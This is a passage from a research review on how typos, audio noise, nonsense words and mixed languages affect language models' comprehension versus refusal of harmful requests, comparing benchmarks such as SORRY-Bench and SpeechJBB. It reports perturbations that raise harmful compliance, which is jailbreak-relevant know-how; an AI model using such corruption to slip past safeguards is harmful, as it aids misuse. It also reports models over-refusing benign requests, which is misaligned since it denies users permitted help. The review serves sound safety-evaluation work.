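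Paraphrase tests understanding more directly, because the model has to state what the user wants. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to recover the content of 2,693 prompts, many of them partly in Chinese or Spanish. A second model judged it correct on 1,895 of them, or 70.4%. A safety-trained model may decline to restate a harmful request, and the scorer would then record a failure to understand. This may be rare, since GPT-4o declined once when Zhou and colleagues had it translate 300 harmful requests.

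The paraphrase also comes from a different prompt, which is a harder problem to fix. A direct question about meaning may lead the model to read more carefully than the request alone did. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used a similar test and reports only an association between its two sets of outputs. Across combinations of model and language, better comprehension was associated with more harm among six open-weight models (a correlation of 0.42) and with less harm among closed ones (−0.39, though chance could plausibly explain that result). Comprehension may help weakly safeguarded models do harm and help better-safeguarded ones recognise what to refuse. Whatever the explanation, researchers cannot infer one curve from the other.

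Asking the model whether a request is harmful is the wrong test of comprehension, although it is close to the judgement a refusal requires. In the study by Han and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B identified what the user wanted to do in 75.3% of cases but the resulting harm in only 37.4%. If researchers used harm classification to measure comprehension, they would count most of these requests as not understood. The benchmark would then exclude the cases it is meant to find, in which the model understands the request but misses the harm. Correctly labelling a request as harmful also doesn't guarantee refusal. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash flagged most of the English single-message attacks in their test as unsafe, yet refused few of them.

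Researchers can avoid asking about harm by using matched benign requests. They give a harmless request the same form and damage as a harmful one, then check whether the model answers it properly. *SpeechJBB* (2026) includes such a control, and deflection on the harmless requests rose from 4.6% to 16.7% when the speech mixed languages. But the matched requests use different words, and if the harmful ones contain more rare technical terms, the same damage may destroy more of their meaning. Matching also gives an estimate for a whole group of requests, so it can't show whether the model understood a particular harmful one.

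For individual requests, the best of these options is to have the tested model paraphrase each request and to score the paraphrase for meaning. Matched benign requests are a useful check because they lack the harmful content that can make a model refuse to restate a request.

### Refusal of harmless requests

Researchers need the matched benign requests for another purpose as well, which is to see whether damage makes the model refuse everything more often. Youden's *J*, a statistic borrowed from medical testing, puts the two refusal rates together. If *B*(*s*) is the refusal rate on benign requests, then

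*J*(*s*) = *R*(*s*) − *B*(*s*)

*J* is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate. Adding invented benign refusal rates to the earlier example gives the following.

| Severity level | *R*(*s*), harmful | *B*(*s*), benign | *J*(*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
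| 3 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

The failure at level 3 is selective, because refusal of harmful requests has fallen a long way while refusal of harmless ones has hardly changed. Between levels 3 and 4, the model becomes worse at telling the two apart, as refusal of harmless requests rises by 32 points and refusal of harmful ones by only 8. The 8-point rise would look like a recovery if harmful requests were measured alone. At level 5, the model refuses nearly everything.

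A change in the form of a request can shift both rates even if it removes no information. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent vision-language models the same text with and without a blank white image attached. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of a set of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts without the image and 63% with it. Two of the other three commercial models also refused far more often with the image, and the third hardly changed. On harmful prompts, the blank image reduced harmful compliance by 5 to 18 points, so a benchmark without benign requests would have shown only an improvement in safety. A test that damages requests shown as images therefore needs a clean image, rather than plain text, as its level 0 baseline. Otherwise, the effect of attaching an image will be mistaken for an effect of the damage.

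Even on undamaged text, ranking models by overall refusal rate can be misleading. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Within a set, the task stays the same, but the target changes from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Of the 19 models, Kimi K2.6 refused most often, at 94.6% of all prompts. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but had the highest *J*, at 0.787.

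The live results table for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* gives the rates behind these scores. Kimi K2.6 refused 95% of the highest-risk prompts but also 91% of the benign ones, a difference of 4 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both refused all the highest-risk prompts, but benign refusals rose from 33% in Opus 4.6 to 77% in Opus 4.7. *J* therefore fell from 0.67 to 0.23, while a chart of *R* alone would show no change.

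*J* depends heavily on which requests count as harmful. The highest-risk prompts in those sets still describe legitimate research, so a model might reasonably answer them. The live table therefore calculates *J* from 15 other prompts with no legitimate purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.92 on these but would score 0.13 on the original high-risk prompts. Models can also get a low *J* for opposite reasons. Kimi K2.6 scores close to zero because it refuses almost everything, and DeepSeek V3.2 because it refuses almost nothing. A benchmark should therefore publish *R* and *B* as well as the difference.

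*J* can fall to zero while refusal of harmful requests stays high. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which calls *J* the harm gap, reports that it fell from 0.82 on plain text to zero on disguised text for one model. That model refused 99% of both harmful and harmless requests when they were disguised.

Plotting the whole range also matters for *J*. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) charts refusal of harmful and harmless prompts as researchers push a model's hidden states harder towards refusal. The gap between the two curves is widest at intermediate strengths and closes as the push grows. The researchers intervened on the model rather than corrupting its input, but testing only at the highest strength would have missed most of the gap.

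### Scoring only the understood requests

Another approach is to discard the requests a model didn't understand and calculate refusal on the rest. Aloufi and colleagues did this for two speech models, Phi-4-Multimodal from Microsoft and Qwen2-Audio from Alibaba. A synthetic voice read out 1,400 harmful requests, 100 in each of 14 categories. A judge model first assessed whether each reply showed that the speech model had understood the request. It then assigned each reply that passed to one of four classes.

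- R0 is an explicit refusal.
- R1 is a harmless answer that does not refuse, such as general advice or discouragement.
- R2 contains risky material along with warnings.
- R3 is a directly harmful answer.

Aloufi and colleagues count both R2 and R3 as harmful compliance, because a warning doesn't make usable instructions safe. These are the averages over the 14 categories.

| | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2-Audio |
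|---|---|---|
| Refusal (R0) | 49.97% | 46.21% |
| Harmless answer (R1) | 39.58% | 41.88% |
| Harmful compliance (R2 and R3) | 9.91% | 11.44% |

Both models refused about half of the requests they understood, but only roughly one reply in ten was harmful. A low refusal rate can therefore exaggerate the danger. On controversial topics, Phi-4-Multimodal refused 10.11% of requests, but 87.64% of its replies were harmless answers and only 1.12% were harmful. On drug abuse, Qwen2-Audio refused 49.44% of requests and still gave harmful replies 21.35% of the time. A selective failure range defined by refusal alone would include the first case and might miss the second, so a benchmark also needs a curve for harmful compliance.

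Safety performance was about 22% worse for Phi-4-Multimodal and 31% worse for Qwen2-Audio when the same requests were spoken rather than written. These losses are relative, so a 22% loss would lower a safety rate of 90% to about 70%. Because the speech was clean, the gap shows the effect of changing from text to speech. The study has no severity levels from which to draw a curve for harmful requests.

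Its comprehension check is also weaker than it sounds. The judge checks comprehension using the same reply that it later scores for safety, and its instructions accept any reply related to the request's intent, including a refusal. This removes nonsense and irrelevant replies, but a model could still pass by answering unintelligible speech with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that," which fits almost any harmful request.

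The check probably removed few replies on clean speech. Aloufi and colleagues don't report how many failed, but their percentages correspond to whole numbers of requests if about 96% of replies passed for Phi-4-Multimodal and 91% for Qwen2-Audio. Under heavy noise the check would remove many more, which creates a problem even if it makes no mistakes.

The requests a model still understands under heavy damage tend to be short and plainly worded, so they are not a random sample. Plain wording may also make harm easier to recognise. Suppose a test has 100 blunt requests and 100 indirect ones, and the model understands all of them when they are clean. At level 4 it understands 80 of the blunt requests and 20 of the indirect ones. The table gives two invented examples of how it might respond to them.

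| | Blunt requests refused | Indirect requests refused | Refusal among all understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 70% |
| Level 4, refusal unaffected by damage | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82% |
| Level 4, refusal weakened by damage | 64 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 70% |

In the middle row, the model refuses 90% of blunt requests and 50% of indirect ones, the same as before the damage. Its score still rises by 12 points because most of the indirect requests have dropped out. In the bottom row, refusal has weakened for both types, to 80% and 30%, but the score is the same as on clean text. A researcher who looked only at the final column would conclude that the damage had not affected refusal.

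Zhou and colleagues state this problem explicitly. Their translations affected comprehension as well as refusal, so limiting the analysis to prompts the model understood changed the population being studied. They use the restricted results only to check the main ones. In their main analysis, Gemini's refusal rate differed by 5.3 points between two partly Spanish versions of each request, and by the same amount between two partly Chinese versions. Among requests Gemini understood in both versions, the Spanish difference shrank to 4.6 points and the Chinese difference grew to 6.0.

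### Following the same requests across levels

Researchers can correct for this by comparing the model's response to each corrupted request with its response to the clean version. In the invented example, they would take the 100 requests that the model still understands at level 4 and look up how it responded to the clean versions. If these requests are typical of their type, the model refused 72 of the 80 blunt ones and 10 of the 20 indirect ones when they were clean, or 82% overall. In the bottom row, it refuses 70%. Because both figures describe the same requests, comparing them reveals a 12-point fall that the overall score hid.

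To measure how refusal degrades, the benchmark must include every request at every severity level, as ImageNet-C does with every photograph. Researchers must also record whether the model understood each version and how it replied, so that they can count switches between refusal and harmful compliance in both directions.

Keeping only the requests that the model can still read makes the sample smaller and easier. A result for requests still readable at level 4 doesn't cover those that became unreadable at level 2, some of which the model may have stopped refusing at level 1. Comparing neighbouring levels helps, because a request then has to stay readable for only one more level to be included. Publishing the number of requests that remain at each level lets readers see how narrow the sample has become. Even a moderate loss leaves little data for comparing refusals. Zhou and colleagues had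 130 requests that Gemini understood in both Spanish versions, and its refusal differed on only eight of them, seven in one direction and one in the other. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

As of early December 2026, no study from this year appears to chart both comprehension and refusal of harmful requests on the same items at several severity levels. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) measures comprehension and safety failures together, but across languages and kinds of text rather than levels of damage. Another benchmark also called *RefusalBench* (2025) plots refusal at three intensities, but its changes make questions unanswerable, so refusing is the correct response.

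*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) has the finest scale, with 15 levels of noise and blur for medical images. It tests whether models abstain when the image no longer shows enough to answer. The last level is an entirely black image, which would be worth copying because a model that refuses when it has received no request can't be responding to harm. As in ImageNet-C, a given level of noise isn't necessarily as severe as the same level of blur.

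*MSI-Bench* (2026) has the nearest design. It uses 96 harmless English recordings in which one person speaks behind another, remixes each at seven loudness ratios, and measures how often models recover the background speech and how often they admit missing it. From the easiest ratio to the hardest, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recovery rate fell from 62.5% to 15.6%, and the share of misses it admitted fell from 44.4% to 6.2%. GPT Realtime 2.1 admitted 42% to 56% of its misses at every ratio. If models behave the same way with harmful requests, some will decline more often as comprehension fails and others will guess at what the user said. The rise in refusal at the top of the invented scale may therefore not appear in every model.

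## Typing errors in written requests

Many researchers have measured how typing errors affect what language models can do, and a few have measured how the errors affect refusal. These studies used different prompts, models and scales of damage, so their results can't be compared to find the range of damage at which models still understand harmful requests but fail to refuse them. The closest text equivalent of ImageNet-C is FineWeb10B-C, from *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), a fixed set of web text with four kinds of typo at five severity levels. It measures how well a model predicts the damaged text and doesn't test refusal.

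### How well models read misspelled text

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* reports the broadest measurement, covering 18 open models and 12 languages. Its program, MulTypo, simulates typing errors on each language's keyboard. It picks long words more often than short ones, then replaces a letter with a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two letters that different hands would type. A rate of 40% means four typos for every ten words. Human judges found English sentences with these errors natural about two-thirds of the time, compared with a third for errors placed without regard to the keyboard.

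The researchers tested typing-error rates of 0, 10, 40 and 70%. In XNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen models' scores barely changed on this task at the 10% rate, and even the OLMo models, trained mostly on English, lost fewer than ten points at 70%. Scores fell more on MGSM, a set of maths problems that take several steps. Qwen's accuracy fell from about 40% to 27% at the highest rate, and Gemma's had already fallen from about 48% to 33% at the 40% rate. The researchers conclude that models can often infer the meaning of noisy text in simple classification, but that errors do more damage when a task requires reasoning.

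Guessing accounts for part of that contrast. XNLI offers three answers, so random guessing scores about 33%. When the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%, Gemma-3-4B's XNLI score fell from 55.8% to 43.2%, so it lost more than half of its margin over guessing. Its MGSM score fell from 53.8% to 38.8%, and because guessing scores almost nothing on MGSM, it lost little more than a quarter of its margin there. By this measure, classification degraded more than arithmetic, at least for this model.

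Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, report a much steeper fall. They altered one character in a set share of the words and tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in English, average accuracy fell from 61.9% with neighbouring-key errors in 5% of words to 19.1% with errors in 30%. Accuracy held up better on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table below gives averages with 10% of words altered, and its last two columns show how much of the margin over guessing remained.

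| Task | Guessing | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters | Margin kept, neighbouring key | Margin kept, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 50% | 85.9% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 74% | 80% |
| PIQA (two options) | 50% | 79.7% | 63.3% | 63.4% | 45% | 45% |
| HellaSwag (four options) | 25% | 61.6% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 63% | 59% |
| GSM8K (free answer) | 0% | 68.6% | 55.7% | 44.4% | 81% | 65% |

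With neighbouring-key errors, GSM8K, the arithmetic task, kept the largest share of its margin over guessing, and PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, kept the smallest. At the 30% error rate, average accuracy over the four tasks was below 40%. Since GSM8K scored 19.1%, the other three tasks, which have fixed options, must have averaged less than 47%, compared with about 42% for guessing. As a group, those three had lost most of their margin, though BoolQ may have held up.

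GSM8K has a separate problem, because typing errors can change its numbers. If 48 becomes 84, the correct answer changes too, and a model that reads the new number correctly is marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that, among problems models had solved in clean form, swapping letters led to wrong answers 77% of the time when a swap hit a number and 33% when it didn't. This probably explains why swaps did far more harm than neighbouring-key errors on GSM8K but not on the other tasks. MulTypo avoids the problem by leaving digits and number words unchanged.

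The size of the effect also varies within the study. In the main test, neighbouring-key errors in 10% of words lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K by 18 points. In a control experiment on 500 problems, the same error rate lowered the same model's score by 5 points.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested a skill closer to what refusal requires, which is recognising what a user wants. The study gave models 500 commands for a voice assistant and had them choose among 60 intents, such as setting an alarm. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean commands, typos lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 25.9 points, while putting everything in lower case did not lower it. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best clean accuracy, at 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points with typos. Its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 62.4%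 on clean commands and lost the least. These losses come from a single random draw of typos, but they vary enough between models that a comprehension curve measured on one is a poor guide to another.

The choice of task also matters for stronger models. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 with MulTypo. At a typo rate of 70%, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 85.7% to 80.8%. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys explicit instructions, fell from 0.784 to 0.529. If a researcher required a model to keep 85% of its clean score to count as understanding misspelled text, GPT-5.2 would pass at this typo rate on MMLU but fail on IFEval.

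Neither test shows whether GPT-5.2 would have understood a harmful request with the same errors. Multiple-choice questions can overestimate comprehension because the options help the model guess what the garbled question said, while arithmetic can underestimate it because one lost digit ruins an answer even if the model understood everything else. Any claim that the model still understands text with errors therefore needs to name the task used to measure comprehension, which is another reason to have the model paraphrase the request itself.

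Evidence conflicts on whether letting a model reason before it answers helps it read text with typing errors. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) built HIVE, a program that reproduces 17 changes typical of typing or dictation. On 164 GSM8K problems with neighbouring-key errors, Qwen3-8B lost 6.8 points without reasoning and 1.8 with it. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-5.4, whose average over four tasks fell by 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 with it on. HIVE protects numbers from these changes, which may account for some of the difference, though the models and tasks differed too. A refusal benchmark would have to use the same reasoning setting for both of its curves.

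### Refusal of misspelled requests

SORRY-Bench (Xie et al.) provides the best-documented figures on refusal. It tested eight models on misspelled and slang versions of its unsafe instructions. The first column of figures below gives the harmful compliance rate on the original wording, and the others give the change from that rate in percentage points.

| Model | Original wording | Misspelled | Slang |
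|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +5 | +12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 0 | +3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | +8 | +5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | +1 | +9 |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | +12 | −4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 35% | −2 | −4 |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | +2 | −11 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | +1 | 0 |

Misspelling raised harmful compliance by about three percentage points on average. With 440 requests in each condition, chance could produce a difference of five or six points, so only the increases for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B stand out clearly. Gemma-7B complied with two-thirds more misspelled requests than original ones. Mistral-7B and OpenChat-3.5 already complied with most of the original requests, so there were fewer refusals that misspelling could turn into compliance.

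Slang is a useful comparison because it changes a request's vocabulary without breaking up words. It isn't corruption, since every word in it can be spelled correctly. GPT-4o's compliance rose more with slang than with misspelling, while Mistral-7B's fell by 11 points.

SORRY-Bench can't locate a selective failure range. It tests only one strength of misspelling, so its results don't form a curve, and it doesn't test whether models understood the misspelled requests. Its judge counts nonsense as refusal, so any confused replies would have offset some of the extra compliance. All eight models are several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of how current models behave.

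In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) applied a wide set of realistic changes, including typos and paraphrases, to harmful queries and compared the safety of several open models' replies before and after. Some replies became less safe, while others that had been unsafe became refusals. The researchers conclude that safety training is fragile and depends on context. Their abstract gives no rates and mentions neither graded severity nor a test of comprehension.

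Net figures like SORRY-Bench's hide changes in both directions, as Sui and colleagues' study of damaged images showed for accuracy. Some changes would also occur without any typos. Hu and colleagues scored the same clean questions twice, with each model set to always choose its most probable next token. Even so, 7.5% of the answers switched between right and wrong because of small differences in how the hardware ran the calculations. Researchers studying refusal likewise need to run the clean request repeatedly as a control before they can attribute a changed reply to a typo.

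### What to count as severity

The misspelled question about the wine stain, "how do i get red wien out of a wol carpt", has three errors. They affect 27% of its 11 words but about 9% of the clean question's 32 letters. If all three errors were in "carpet", the share of letters affected would be the same and the share of words would drop to 9%, yet the question would probably be harder to understand. Researchers can also count how many of the clean question's tokens remain in the misspelled version. This count depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into the fragments the model processes.

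A rate such as 10% therefore means different things in different studies. The table includes *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026), which measured how noise changes the output of 18 language models.

| Study | What a rate of 10% means |
|---|---|
| MulTypo | One typo for every ten words, numbers protected |
| Zhu and colleagues | One altered character in each of 10% of words, numbers not protected |
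| Hu and colleagues | One to three edits in each of 10% of eligible words, numbers protected |
| Tao and colleagues | A one-in-ten chance of replacing each character |

If each character has a 10% chance of being replaced, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error. This is far harsher than altering one character in 10% of words.

Hu and colleagues varied the number of affected words and the number of edits in each word separately. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words had errors and then fell, dropping 30 to 40 points on GSM8K when every word had one. Errors did more harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three edits in each of 20% of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as one edit in each of 50%, although the total number of edits was similar. A reader can usually work out a word with one wrong letter from context, but not a word with three.

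Concentrating the errors can have the opposite effect on a different kind of model. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) measures how many misread letters in transcripts of Greek papyri a program can tolerate before it drops below 90% of its score on clean text. For a classifier that counts short letter sequences, the limit was 12.5% of letters when sorting documents by type and 20% when telling everyday documents from literature. Those limits rose to 17.5% and 30% when the errors came in runs of two to four letters, because runs spoil fewer sequences. The classifier doesn't use context to repair words, so spreading the errors out doesn't help it. The 90% rule would also be a simple way to set a comprehension threshold for chat models, but each threshold would hold only for one task and one pattern of errors, since the classifier's limits varied with both.

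The number of edited letters is a poor way to compare the severity of different kinds of typo. When Hu and colleagues altered 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4. Across the 18 changes in their main analysis, most of them typical of dictation, accuracy fell more when fewer of the question's original tokens survived (a correlation of 0.79). Adding new tokens did little harm if the original ones stayed.

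Token survival can't be the whole explanation. In the control experiment by Zhu and colleagues, swapped letters and neighbouring-key errors each left about 92% of tokens intact. If that holds more generally, token survival can't explain a tenfold difference between swapping letters and replacing them. The kind of fragment also seems to matter. On Llama-3.3-70B, errors typical of scanned text broke up more words than swaps did, but accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems was 91% with scanning errors, 79% with swaps and 95% on clean text. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models' training data already contained the fragments that scanning errors produce.

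Tao and colleagues found that, at the same nominal rate, replacing random characters disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting whole words. The size of the disturbance depended on the tokenizer, so models diverged more under character errors than under missing words. This is a further difficulty with using tokens as a unit, because a severity level defined by surviving tokens would require different damaged text for each model. The benchmark would then lose ImageNet-C's advantage of giving every model identical inputs.

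It would be better to define the levels by the number of affected words and the edits in each, use the same damaged text for every model, and report each model's token survival as an outcome. Researchers would still need to adapt this approach for other writing systems. In Korean, each written syllable combines several letters called jamo. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that errors in single jamo lower accuracy more than missing spaces do, including in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters.

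The effect of a given typo rate also depends on the writer's English. Liu and colleagues rewrote test questions to resemble the English of beginners with eight different first languages, then added typos. On MMLU, the rewriting alone lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 20.6 points on average and typos at the 70% rate lowered it by 19.1, but the two together lowered it by 26.9, well below their sum. GPT-5.2's losses were additive, at about 15 points from the rewriting, 5 from typos and 20 from both. In multi-turn conversations, GPT-5.2 did worse with both than the separate losses would predict. A comprehension threshold set using typos in fluent English may therefore be too high or too low for someone still learning the language, depending on the model and task.

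### Why understanding might outlast refusal

A tokenizer normally passes a common word such as "carpet" to the model as one token but may split "carpt" into several pieces. The model then has to work out the intended word from those pieces and the rest of the sentence. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters do this. They deleted words from questions, replaced words, shuffled the letters inside them or inserted irrelevant sentences. Shuffling letters did less harm than deleting or replacing words.

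Garg and Beck looked for where the repair takes place by running a damaged question through a model and, at a chosen layer, replacing some of its hidden states with those from the clean question. They measured how much this changed the model's score for the correct answer. Replacing the states at the damaged words had the largest effect in the early layers. The undamaged words mattered more in later layers, and eventually almost all of the effect came from the final position, where the model produces its answer. Small models that Garg and Beck trained only on clean number sequences could still continue many damaged sequences correctly, so models can develop some ability to repair damaged text without training on it.

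Refusal may benefit less from this repair. If safety training tied refusal partly to the usual tokens of certain words, a misspelling could break that link while the model still recovered enough of the meaning to answer. Research on adversarial spellings has also linked some failures of refusal to changes in how words divide into tokens. In SORRY-Bench, rewording requests in slang, with no misspelling, raised GPT-4o's harmful compliance by 12 points, which suggests that refusal in some older models depended on vocabulary. This result is also evidence against broken tokens being the only cause, because slang can change the words without breaking them up.

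There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Deciding that a request is harmful takes less information than carrying it out. A model might recognise a dangerous subject from a few legible words, but it would need the details to give a useful answer. The model would then still refuse at levels of damage where it could no longer give much help. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also found a harmfulness signal at the end of an instruction, where the model could already have repaired the damaged words. If the model uses the repaired meaning to recognise harm, that recognition should fail at about the same level of damage as comprehension.

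The effect of a typing error may also depend on whether the rest of the request can make up for the damaged word. Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in maths problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Scores fell by 21.0 points when the swaps were in the part needed for the solution and by 2.5 when they were in the irrelevant part. In a harmful request, the word that shows the harm is often also the word the model needs in order to help. If that word is beyond repair, the model can't recognise the danger, but it can't do much harm either. For refusal alone to fail, the model must be able to repair the word well enough to answer but not well enough to refuse, and there may be few levels of damage at which that happens.

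Researchers could test the token-based explanation by placing typos at random, rather than searching for errors that defeat a model, and recording whether each one fell on a word that signals harm, much as Zhu and colleagues recorded which errors fell on numbers. They would then compare refusal rates among requests that the model had paraphrased correctly. If the explanation is right, refusal should fall more when errors land on words that signal harm than when the same number land elsewhere. If refusal falls equally in both cases, the model is probably responding to the untidiness of the whole message. Matched benign requests with the same errors would show whether the model had become more willing to answer everything.

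Experiments on misspelled requests need to control for token count, because misspelled text usually takes more tokens than clean text. Zhu and colleagues padded clean maths problems with neutral words to match the length of the misspelled ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% on the padded problems and 64.2% on those with neighbouring-key errors. With 500 problems in each group, this two-point gap could easily be due to chance. A refusal study would need many more requests to separate the effect of the misspellings themselves from that of added length.

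Models that don't use word fragments offer a more direct test of whether broken tokens weaken refusal. Tao and colleagues found that a text encoder that reads single characters stayed robust to character errors, since it has no larger tokens to break. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) compares BERT, an older model that reads word fragments, with one that reads text as an image, at typo rates from 5% to 40%. Neither study tested chat models trained to refuse. Researchers could give that training to a character-based model and a token-based one whose comprehension declines similarly as typos increase. If refusal fell equally early in both, broken tokens could not be the main reason.

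The method used by Garg and Beck could show where inside a model the two abilities diverge. Researchers would restore the clean hidden states at the damaged words, one layer at a time, and find the last layer at which this brings back a refusal and the last at which it improves a paraphrase. If refusal depends on the original tokens, restoring these states should help refusal only in the earliest layers. Researchers could also measure the harmfulness signal at the end of damaged requests that the model interpreted correctly but carried out. A weak signal would mean that the model hadn't detected the harm, while a strong one would point to a failure between detecting harm and refusing, which broken tokens alone wouldn't explain.

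Hidden states might supply an estimate of comprehension from the same run that produces the reply, which a separate request for a paraphrase can't do. Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would fail to answer a damaged question, using only the first layer's hidden state. Given one failure and one success, it assigned the higher risk to the failure about 78% of the time. That is too inaccurate to decide whether a model understood a particular request. The classifier was also trained on ordinary questions with known answers, so researchers would have to train a version for refusal on matched benign requests, then check that it still worked on harmful ones.

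## Nonsense words in spoken requests: SpeechJBB

*SpeechJBB*, a 2026 benchmark of spoken requests, measures refusal at four strengths of damage, which makes it the closest published study to a severity curve for refusal. The studies of typing errors measured either comprehension at several strengths or refusal at only one. *SpeechJBB* tests nine audio models, language models that accept recordings as well as text.

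SpeechJBB builds on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts. The researchers translated the English requests into German, Spanish, French and Italian, and also wrote versions that mix two of the five languages in one sentence. A synthetic voice read all 15 versions, five in a single language and ten mixed, so each model received 1,500 harmful recordings. The researchers then repeated the test with nonsense words added to the requests at 10, 30 and 50%. Native speakers checked that a listener could still recover the original request.

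A judge model, GPT-4.1, labelled each reply as refusal, deflection or harmful compliance. These are the averages over the nine models.

| Nonsense words added | Refusal | Deflection | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.24% | 5.36% | 18.37% |
| 10% | 72.1% | 7.6% | 20.3% |
| 30% | 65.6% | 11.9% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 63.4% | 11.9% | 24.6% |

Each step lowers refusal and raises harmful compliance. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 17.7% to 19.0% for compliance without nonsense words. The same method gives a margin of about 0.7 points at the other three levels, so none of the four intervals overlap. This method treats every reply as independent, but each model answered 15 versions of the same 100 requests, so the uncertainty about how the models would handle a different 100 requests is larger.

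For individual models, a two-proportion test on the published rates shows a clear rise in compliance at the 10% nonsense-word level for only three of the nine (Gemma 3n, Gemma 4 and Voxtral). At the 50% level, compliance clearly rises for eight models and falls for one. If nonsense words had no consistent effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

Two-thirds of the recordings without nonsense words mix languages, so that level is also not a clean input in ImageNet-C's sense, and the single-language recordings make a better baseline. On those, compliance rose 7.2 points as nonsense words were added, from 16.39% to 18.12%, 21.59% and 23.55%. On mixtures without English, it started at 20.92% and rose 4.6 points. The researchers don't break down refusal and deflection by language mix once nonsense words are present, so any analysis of all three labels has to use the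 averages over the 15 versions.

### Where the lost refusals went

Refusal fell by 12.8 points between the first and last levels, while the share of requests on which the models gave harmful help rose by 6.2 points. The refusal curve alone would therefore overstate the increase in harmful help.

Refusal averaged 67.0% over the three levels with nonsense words, 9.2 points below the level without them. Compliance rose by 4.1 points and deflection by 5.1, so a little under half of the lost refusals became harmful help, though that share changes from level to level.

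| Step | Refusal | Deflection | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to 10% | −4.1 | +2.2 | +1.9 |
| 10% to 30% | −6.5 | +4.3 | +2.2 |
| 30% to 50% | −2.2 | 0.0 | +2.1 |

Compliance rises by about two points at every step, while deflection rises at first and then levels off. Refusal falls least at the last step, but almost all of the refusals lost there became harmful answers.

These are net changes, so they may hide some requests that moved from deflection to compliance while others moved from refusal to deflection.

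The split also varies between models. Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral's Voxtral, both open models, each lost about 20 points of refusal by the 50% level. For Gemma 4, 15.5 of those points became harmful compliance, but for Voxtral only 6.8 did. A benchmark that recorded only refusals would show about the same decline for both.

A more extreme case comes from written requests. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced deflection as a third label because models often misunderstood harmful requests in African languages. GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell from 56.3% in English to 17.8% on average in those languages, but its harmful compliance barely changed, from 39.9% to 38.1%, while deflection rose from 3.8% to 44.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate fell almost as much, from 81.0% to 43.4%, and its harmful compliance rose from 13.9% to 32.6%. Judged by refusal alone, the two models would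 seem to have degraded about equally, although only Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more harmful help.

GPT-3.5's safeguards may have weakened even though its compliance rate stayed steady. If a model understands fewer requests but complies with the same number, it must be complying with a larger share of those it understands.

### How far to trust the labels

All of the results above depend on the judge's ability to tell deflection from the other two labels. Two people checked a sample of the judge's labels. The published figures imply that the sample had 180 replies, 45 from each of four conditions. The two people agreed with each other on 88.9% of replies to single-language requests, 86.7% for mixtures with English, 84.4% for mixtures without English and 86.7% for requests with nonsense words. The highest and lowest figures differ by only two replies out of 45, so they are no evidence that one condition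 is harder to label than another.

The judge agreed with the people in 306 of 360 comparisons, or 85%, which is about as often as they agreed with each other.

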